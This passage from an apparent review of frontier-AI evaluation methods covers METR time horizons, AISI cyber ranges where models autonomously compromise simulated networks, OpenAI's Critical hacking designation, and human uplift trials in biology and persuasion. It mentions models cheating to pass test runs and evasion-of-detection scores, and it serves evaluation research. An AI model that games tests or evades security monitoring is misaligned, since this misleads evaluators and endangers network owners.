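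Such a sample may leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a model passes 600 runs, of which 60 are flagged, and reviewers read 50 of the remaining 540 without finding any cheating. The true cheating rate among the unflagged passes could still be as high as about 6%, or more than 30 runs. Those runs would hardly change the result if they were spread evenly over the suite, but they could change it substantially if they were all on the longest tasks, so it makes sense to read every pass on those tasks and sample the rest.

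Reading only the transcripts of successful runs would also bias the result downwards, because reviewers would remove false successes but never find false failures, such as a solved task marked as failed because the test software crashed. Failed runs on short tasks deserve particular attention, since a few mistaken failures there can noticeably lower the 80% horizon.

### Does the horizon carry over to real work?

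Even when a model passes a well-made test without cheating, the result may be weak evidence of how it would perform in a workplace. METR's first paper listed several ways in which its tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin bases much of his argument on them. Software scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. The model never has to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to use a scarce resource efficiently, and few penalize a single mistake heavily. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

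METR agrees with much of this. It says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work, and it expects horizons on different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. In its own studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

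One of these studies, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), examined whether software repairs that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified were good enough to use. It reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. If that proportion held for tasks of every length, an agent that passed all the tests would have only half its work accepted, and an agent that passed fewer would have no 50% time horizon by the maintainers' standard. Some of the rejected repairs might have needed only minor changes, though. A human programmer usually gets comments and a chance to revise, and METR's own warning was about how useful agents are without more elicitation or human feedback.

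The most direct evidence on AI research comes from the companies that do it. OpenAI's November update *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents independently complete real research tasks at the company. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

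The averages conceal large differences between kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

A change in the mix of tasks could therefore move the overall figure even if the agents stayed the same. The Russian technology site iXBT.com, in *OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks* (2026), reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. The figures understate the improvement if researchers started handing over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

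In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best agents for three months. But they credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's recent models. One researcher who works on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, said an agent had suggested important ideas.

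The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that data like these show that the famous chart is badly misleading. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and tool failures. Naam compares these figures with the horizons predicted by the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. The predictions are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times his estimates.

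Some of that gap exists because METR's times are for people new to a project. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster, but allowing for the full tenfold difference still leaves a three- or fourfold gap. The predicted horizons are extrapolated from a general index, so part of the error may come from the rule of thumb rather than METR's measurements. Alternative curves can also double an 80% horizon, which makes a three- or fourfold gap less conclusive.

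Naam's second claim, that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, may be more important. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take about a year and a half at METR's reported rate. If real-world horizons are growing more slowly, the gap will widen.

OpenAI's published averages allow a rough check. One can assign the two groups of tasks lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and draw METR's curve through the two success rates.

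| Month | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | About 2.2 hours | About 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon rose by only about 30% in seven months. The October figure matches Naam's partly by luck, since he had fuller data and made an adjustment. The 80% figures are also extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those in the two groups. Still, the same data can support a claim of rapid or slow progress, depending on which reliability level the reader uses.

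The right success rate to require depends on how someone would use the agent. If a researcher can easily check the work and ask for another attempt, an agent that succeeds half the time may save a lot of time. An agent that must complete ten steps in a row unchecked, with an 80% chance of success at each, has only an 11% chance of completing all ten. Naam's choice of 80% therefore suits questions about research with little human involvement better than questions about whether agents speed up researchers who supervise them.

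METR's stated limits only partly address the criticism. METR says that a time horizon isn't the length of job a model can take over, and that it expects horizons to differ widely between kinds of work. But METR prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of risks from autonomous AI, and research inside an AI company is central to those risks. A several-fold difference between horizons on the test suite and on that research is a serious problem for anyone using the trend to predict when research will be automated.

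METR has also tried measuring agents on a real research problem in dollars instead of human hours. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that people needed about 16 hours of work, costing about $2,500, for each 1% improvement in speed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs, and looked for the budget at which the models and people would achieve the same improvement. METR calls this budget the expenditure horizon, and below it the AI is the cheaper choice.

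The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original. Easy gains were scarce because the models started from a version that volunteers had already improved dozens of times. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

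METR has since examined how much AI speeds up work inside a company, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and has begun to test people working with models. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Everyone worked on the same task, which avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's data, where researchers choose which work to give the agents.

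## Simulated cyberattacks

Most agent tests of hacking are capture-the-flag puzzles, which each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a single program. An attack on a company's network takes dozens of steps across many machines, and most steps depend on what the attacker gained earlier. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of getting 32 in a row right is 0.95<sup>32</sup>, or about 19%. An agent can often retry a failed step, so its real chance may be much better, but only if it detects the failure and finds another approach. Evaluators built cyber ranges, where a model attempts a whole attack, partly to test this.

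Puzzles were also getting too easy. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the institute's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts.

Ranges seem to measure something that puzzles miss. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's puzzles but did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5 on a range. Another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, trailed the best closed models by about four months on puzzles and about seven on the range. When a model gets stuck on a range, AISI can't tell whether it lacks a particular hacking skill or can't carry out a long plan.

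*RangeFactory* (2026) found a similar weakness on a larger scale. Models that gained a first foothold in a simulated network often failed to extend it. The paper's system of AI agents links known vulnerabilities into these networks, called ranges, and produced 1,148 of them from 287 chains of attack. Because there are four ranges for every chain, the sample is less varied than 1,148 unrelated ranges would be. The chains are also linear and use published vulnerabilities, so they provide little evidence of whether a model can choose between routes or find a new one.

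### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. McFadyen and colleagues, who reused AISI's results, say the steps are grouped into nine milestones, so that a failed run still gets credit for how far it got.

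The table gives the main results, along with those from two other AISI ranges: Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment, and the much harder Zero Energy.

| Published | Model | Range | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
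| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of The Last Ones, so the simulation could no longer distinguish very well between the best models.

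Partial credit measures progress in runs that a model doesn't finish. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it averaged 16 steps. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could apparently get past some obstacle in the middle of the attack, but not reliably. The steps also differ in difficulty, so a model that completes 16 of them isn't necessarily halfway to completing the attack.

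A model can also fail a range because of a part that doesn't test the skill in question. The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck on the ordinary office systems, so AISI didn't conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

### Three runs out of ten

The later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and the first version in three of ten, but this is weak evidence that the later version was better. The 95% confidence intervals for their success rates are about 26% to 88% and 7% to 65%. If the two versions were equally good, nine successes in twenty runs would still split at least as unevenly as six and three about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. The later version's success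 on Cooling Tower makes an improvement more likely.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed two of ten runs, and AISI later reported three. Neither figure is enough to tell whether GPT-5.5 was better or worse than the first version of Mythos Preview.

AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its puzzle results because it has so few ranges, and more runs on the same network wouldn't solve that problem.

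Even so, one complete run can matter a great deal for a capability threshold, because no model is likely to complete 32 connected steps by luck. Unless the model exploited a fault in the simulation, a single success shows that it can carry out this kind of attack. Even a low success rate may be enough for attackers, who can try many companies.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

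### Adding defences

AISI's first two ranges had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies use. Setting off alarms also didn't lower a model's score. In a real company, security staff might notice the intrusion after five steps and disconnect the affected machine. A criminal who is caught may also lose tools and access that took months to acquire, or go to prison.

This omission matters because models may be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra averaged 52% success on evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involved finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Astra scored 100% and Sol 85%. Testing on a range without alarms may therefore exaggerate how much more dangerous a new model is.

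Zero Energy partly fixes this. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger access controls and software that monitors each machine for malicious activity. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The models had to obtain an administrator's credential in the research network, but AISI planted no route to it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the range took five months to build and that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

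Leaving out a planted route makes the test more realistic but failures harder to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI wouldn't have known whether the models lacked the ability or the network had no way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) ruled out the second explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, because both newer models found a way through on every run they completed. The difference between them and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck. A model that succeeds 78% of the time has only about a 5% chance of completing all twelve runs, as GPT-6.2 Astra did.

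The attacks were cheap. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models designed experiments to test their ideas and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

The test still made the attack easier than it should have been. AISI turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A faulty network setting also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI acknowledged the models had started from "a position of assumed compromise", though without login credentials. The result is therefore good evidence of what the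 models can do inside such a network, but much weaker evidence that they could get in. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

No one tried to stop the attack, either. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh, who said the results weren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The results also don't show what an ordinary customer could do with Astra, because AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. AISI ran the tests without internet access, a sensible precaution after other evaluations had reached real systems.

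Zero Energy differed from real networks in some ways that made it harder to attack. It had no careless employees or neglected old machines, and Haigh noted that it may be more secure than many real company networks. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. That judgement draws on the NCSC's knowledge of companies' security, which researchers cannot get from testing models on a range.

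There is also some direct evidence that the skills carry over to real systems. In a two-week exercise in 2026, AISI staff used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of the institute's research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. But the models were working for the system's owner and did not need to avoid detection, so the exercise is better evidence of their value to defenders than of their ability to carry out a hostile attack.

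### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI had only two ranges in May 2026, too few to show a trend, so it estimated the pace of progress from its puzzles. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the method. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the puzzles and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated each model's 80% time horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

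To find the doubling time *D*, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date:

*h*(*t*) = *h*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*/*D*</sup>.

Here *h*<sub>0</sub> is the horizon at the start of the period and *t* is the number of months since then. A shorter doubling time makes a large difference over a year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, made in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
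| AISI, made in February 2026, for models since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, for models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

Lyptus's figure, which The Decoder reports, comes from a separate study with ten professional security experts and uses a 50% success rate. It gives independent support for a doubling time of around five months, although Lyptus's estimate for the whole period since 2019 is 9.8 months. AISI's estimate doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out each model in turn gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

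Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the February trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell from its puzzles whether progress had sped up for good. Only six of them take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a low cap that it keeps to make scores comparable over time. AISI therefore couldn't measure an upper limit for the model's horizon.

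### Why OpenAI called Astra Critical

OpenAI's safety framework has two capability thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many important, well-protected real systems and turn them into working exploits, with no human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

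OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.

In August 2026, OpenAI said early results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two flaws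 that weren't publicly known, which is hard to explain by memorisation.

Both tests start from known flaws, so high scores on them don't meet either condition. Stronger evidence comes from assessments in which experts had Astra work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and built working exploits from them, so it can do what the first condition describes on at least two systems. OpenAI doesn't specify in its definition how many systems count as "many", so it had to make a judgement.

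Tests that Irregular ran with OpenAI give a more mixed picture. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark gives models goals to reach on real software and devices with no planted flaws. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains that Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as the strength of the defences and how many people have already examined the system. Hidden markers, such as an app with a unique name, show when a model has gained unauthorised access, even if it never reaches the goal.

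Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the predictions were only a rough guide to how hard the challenges were for models. But neither model solved an Elite challenge, and Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

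That seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding. Irregular and OpenAI may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's experts may have given Astra a better set-up. Astra's failures in Irregular's tests don't rule out success elsewhere, and OpenAI's working exploits show that it can succeed against some strong defences, though not that it can do so across many systems. OpenAI's decision was therefore reasonable as a precaution, but the published evidence doesn't clearly show that Astra met the first condition.

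Zero Energy bears more directly on the second condition, because the models were given only a goal and had to work out their own attack. The Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, in *Two OpenAI models autonomously compromised "Zero Energy"*, reports that AISI thought the models' behaviour supported the Critical designation. However, the result came three months after OpenAI's decision, and the attack began inside the network, so it wasn't quite an attack from start to finish.

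## Trials with human users

Cyber ranges test a model working alone. In many threat models, however, a person does the work with a model's help, and the model's own score poorly predicts how much that person gains. Trials with human users measure this gain, called uplift, directly by comparing people who have the model with people who have only their earlier tools.

### Defining uplift

Suppose 10 out of 100 novices succeed at a laboratory task with only the internet, and 15 out of another 100 succeed when they also have a model. The success rate is five percentage points higher with the model, or 1.5 times as high. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) are about 1.6 times as high. Readers can't tell from the 1.6 figure alone how many more people succeeded.

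Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend a ratio:

*U* = performance with the model / performance without it.

This ratio is easy to understand and works for many kinds of task, but it doesn't show how often people succeed without the model. A *U* of 5 could mean four extra successes per thousand attempts (from 0.1% to 0.5%) or 400 (from 10% to 50%). If nobody succeeds without the model, *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given people a new capability. In a small trial, though, it may be due to chance. If the true success rate without the model is 10%, a control group of 20 people has about a 12% chance of producing no successes.

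Organisations also use the word for different things, as Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues point out in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). The broadest definition, in *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) from the non-profit research institute RAND, counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI. AISI has reserved the term for studies of how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it in much the same way as AISI but doesn't define it precisely enough to measure. OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model version over another, which needn't involve people.

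Even with an agreed formula, the result depends on what the control group is allowed to use. A model could help people much more than a search engine does but hardly more than its predecessor. Researchers who want to know what models add to the ordinary internet have to block the AI-written answers that search engines now show. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may care more about what it adds to the models people already have. METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5 measured this by giving the control group the older Opus 4.6.

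### How researchers run a trial

RAND's suggestions cover the design, implementation, execution and documentation of a study. They are meant to make results valid and reproducible, partly for companies that must evaluate their models under the EU's AI Act. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, mentioned earlier, shows what such a study involves. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* as the largest and longest of its kind.

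Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so they need a harmless stand-in. Hong and colleagues chose five laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. The materials for each task were unrelated to the others, so nobody could combine them into something harmful. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks didn't include buying supplies, setting up a laboratory, or joining the steps into one project.

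An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in qualities nobody measured, such as patience or steady hands. If people had chosen their own group, the keenest might have picked the models. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before being assigned, and the researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group. The model group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

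Hong and colleagues registered their primary outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks, before the trial began. With five tasks and several ways to score each one, researchers who choose the outcome afterwards can often find a comparison that supports what they hoped to show. They counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, because otherwise a group could have looked better just because its struggling members had left. After the trial, they lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original level, but they did so before they knew who had been in which group, which limits the room for bias.

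Two coordinators collected samples under code names and mixed the groups together, so the assessors didn't know which samples came from model users. Blind grading is harder when the result is a written plan. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, responses written with models averaged about 92 words, compared with 41 for those written without, and contained more step-by-step lists. A grader could probably guess from the style which group many of the responses came from.

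### What the laboratory trial could detect

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points. A standard formula for its standard error gives

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038,

and so a 95% interval of about −8.8 to 6.1 points. That formula is unreliable with only nine successes. Hong and colleagues used Newcombe's method, which starts with a separate interval for each group. These run from about 2.0% to 12.6% with models and from 2.8% to 14.5% without. The method then combines the distances from each group's result to the ends of its interval:

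- upper limit: −1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.7²) ≈ 6.9 points
- lower limit: −1.4 − √(3.2² + 7.9²) ≈ −9.9 points

The trial therefore leaves quite different possibilities open.

| Possible effect of the models on completion | Does the 95% interval exclude it? |
|---|---|
| It halves, from 6.6% to 3.3% | No |
| It stays the same | No |
| It doubles, from 6.6% to 13.2% | No |
| It rises by ten points | Yes |
| It rises by 21.6 points, the effect the researchers planned to detect | Yes |

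The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. Because so few people finished, the trial had much less statistical power than planned. It would have needed about 440 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

"No significant difference" is thus weak evidence that models don't help. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data exclude it. Their example is a fivefold uplift. Hong and colleagues' interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so their trial would pass with a fivefold limit but fail with a twofold one. A doubling could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

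On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though chance could still explain this difference (*p* = 0.059). Those who succeeded with models did so about six days sooner. The model group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between people. They estimated that access to AI models makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, even though the raw ratio was 0.79, because the calculation also used results from tasks where the group with AI access did better. This makes sense if AI models help about equally with related tasks, but that may not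 be true, since the group with AI access did slightly worse at assembling DNA. The most likely reading of the trial is that AI models provide a modest benefit, but the evidence for this is weak.

### Why a computer-based study found much more

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, found a large benefit from access to models. They gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten people without science backgrounds answered six sets of written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on coding tasks and a long virology design problem. Most of these 47 did a single task in one condition, and the longest task allowed up to 13 hours.

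| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Success without models | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Success with models | 5.2% | Over 17% |
| Ratio | 0.79 | About 3.5 |
| Odds ratio | 0.78 | 4.16 |

Novices with models gave correct answers about three and a half times as often as novices without them. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the odds ratio.

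Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. On questions about human pathogens, they scored 41.3%, compared with 10.4% for those without. The exception was the virology design problem, where they scored 53.4% and the control group scored 58.2%. Everyone working on that problem had received the key scientific paper, so models had less to add. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

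This study has weaknesses that the laboratory trial didn't have. Ten people produced all the answers to the written questions, and they switched between conditions in a fixed order instead of a random one. Some participants had experience of evaluating models or writing prompts, which many novices lack. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline, but the experts had at most 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 on some of those tests. The difference in time limits doesn't affect the measured uplift, because novices without models had the same 90 minutes.

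Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between the two studies. With a baseline success rate of 5%, Zhang and colleagues' interval corresponds to a rate about 2.4 to 5.3 times as high, which barely overlaps with the laboratory trial's range for a typical task. Newer models don't explain the gap either, since people in both studies used systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The difference in safeguards would have pushed the results the other way, because only the laboratory trial switched off the safety classifiers.

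The outcomes were very different, though. Someone who makes a mistake on a written test loses one question, while contaminating the cells in a laboratory can use up days and delay everything that depends on them. The primary outcome in the laboratory also required success at all three core tasks.

The tasks also required physical skills that are hard to convey in text. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But manual skill can't be the whole explanation, because participants assembling DNA first had to choose the right fragments and materials on a computer. Models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests sooner, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as people without them. So at least some of the difficulty came from the kind of problem on which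 Zhang and colleagues found uplift.

Their results offer a partial explanation. On the molecular biology questions, novices with models scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5%, while the best model working alone scored 49.2%. The novices may not have known what to ask, or which of two conflicting answers was right. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although a photograph can show whether cells are healthy. People who used models more weren't clearly more successful at growing cells, but the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use may still have helped.

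The most plausible explanation is that the tasks and outcomes explain most of the gap, and users' difficulty in getting good advice explains some of the rest. That difficulty could ease quickly, even without better models, as people get used to working with them.

### Measuring a real decision

In a persuasion experiment, researchers want to test the conversation itself, so they don't need a stand-in for physical work. AISI and researchers at Oxford compared models with experienced persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). For one experiment, they recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes.

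The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points compared with a control group. The AI shifted them by a further 5.9 points (95% interval: 4.3 to 7.5). The researchers also measured whether the conversations led people to give money to charity. Relative to the control group, the AI's effect on donations was between 16.6 and 26.0 points (95% interval), and the canvassers' was 6.6 points.

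Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than stated opinions, because someone can call a conversation convincing without giving any money. People who spoke to the AI also rated it higher on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers had listed in advance, including giving facts about what a donation would achieve. These ratings don't show which technique worked, since people who had just decided to donate may have judged the whole conversation more favourably.

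The result covers text conversations only. Canvassers who usually work on doorsteps can't use their voice, face or timing in a chat window, so the comparison may favour the AI. The result also measures the model's own effect on people, not how much it would help a propagandist. To estimate that uplift, researchers would need a group of human persuaders who could use the model. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Zhang and colleagues could tell how much of the models' help their novices failed to use only because they had also tested the models alone.

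### Cost, speed and the choice of participants

Participants in the laboratory trial attended 37 sessions on average, about 22,600 hours of work in total. At $28 an hour, the lower of the two rates that Zhang and colleagues paid, wages alone would cost about $630,000. With 440 people in each group, wages would cost about $3.6 million, not including rent, equipment and staff.

Smaller studies are affordable but can rarely answer the main question. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a complex procedure, some with OpenAI's o1 and the internet and others with only the internet. The pilot was too small to yield statistically significant results, but by watching people work with the model, the researchers identified several points where controls might limit malicious use without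 preventing beneficial use. Such observations can make a pilot worth running, as long as nobody treats its lack of a significant result as evidence of safety.

Proposed standards differ in how much statistical evidence they require. Kelly and colleagues set a strict significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, so that researchers don't announce effects that aren't real. Vaccaro and colleagues think missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, so they recommend the usual 0.05 level and a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. Combining the 0.005 level with that 95% chance would take about 50% more participants than following Vaccaro and colleagues alone. For a decision about releasing a model, it makes more sense to prioritize avoiding missed effects, since developers can follow up a false alarm with another study.

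Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it the following February. GPT-5 came out with about two weeks of the trial left, so participants had little chance to use it, and developers have released several generations since. To keep up, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores:

*U* ≈ β<sub>1</sub>*B*<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>*B*<sub>2</sub> + … + β<sub>*n*</sub>*B*<sub>*n*</sub>.

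Each *B* is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from past trials. A developer could then save human trials for spot checks and for models with a high predicted uplift. The idea is sensible, but estimating the weights requires comparable trials with many different models, and few such trials exist.

The choice of participants matters as much as their number. Most people in the laboratory trial were undergraduates from around Boston, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An attacker, however, might be a trained biologist who has never worked with viruses, or might have accomplices and a year to practise. Zhang proposes that evaluators describe the attacker before a study begins, much as medical researchers register their plans. The description would cover the attacker's technical sophistication, knowledge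 of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

An average can also hide a model's effect on the most capable novices, who may be the only ones able to carry out an attack. If a model helps only the top 2%, the overall success rate will hardly change. In the laboratory trial, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test had nearly twice the odds of growing cells, while earlier biology experience made no visible difference. Hong and colleagues found no subgroup that gained much more from models than others, but they could check this only for growing cells because too few people completed the later tasks.

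Ethical limits make it harder to know whether a trial's result carries over to a real attack. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing whether performance on a harmless task predicts performance on similar harmless tasks, and requiring the prediction to explain more than 25% of the variation. A prediction that meets this threshold could still leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody can check whether performance on the harmless tasks predicts performance on the dangerous one.

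Kelly and colleagues want researchers to disclose their methods, share their data and code, and have an independent party verify the results. But a study that produces detailed attack plans can't publish them. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI institutes run a secure registry, with restricted storage and an independent review of methods before data collection begins.

### Threshold exceedance criteria

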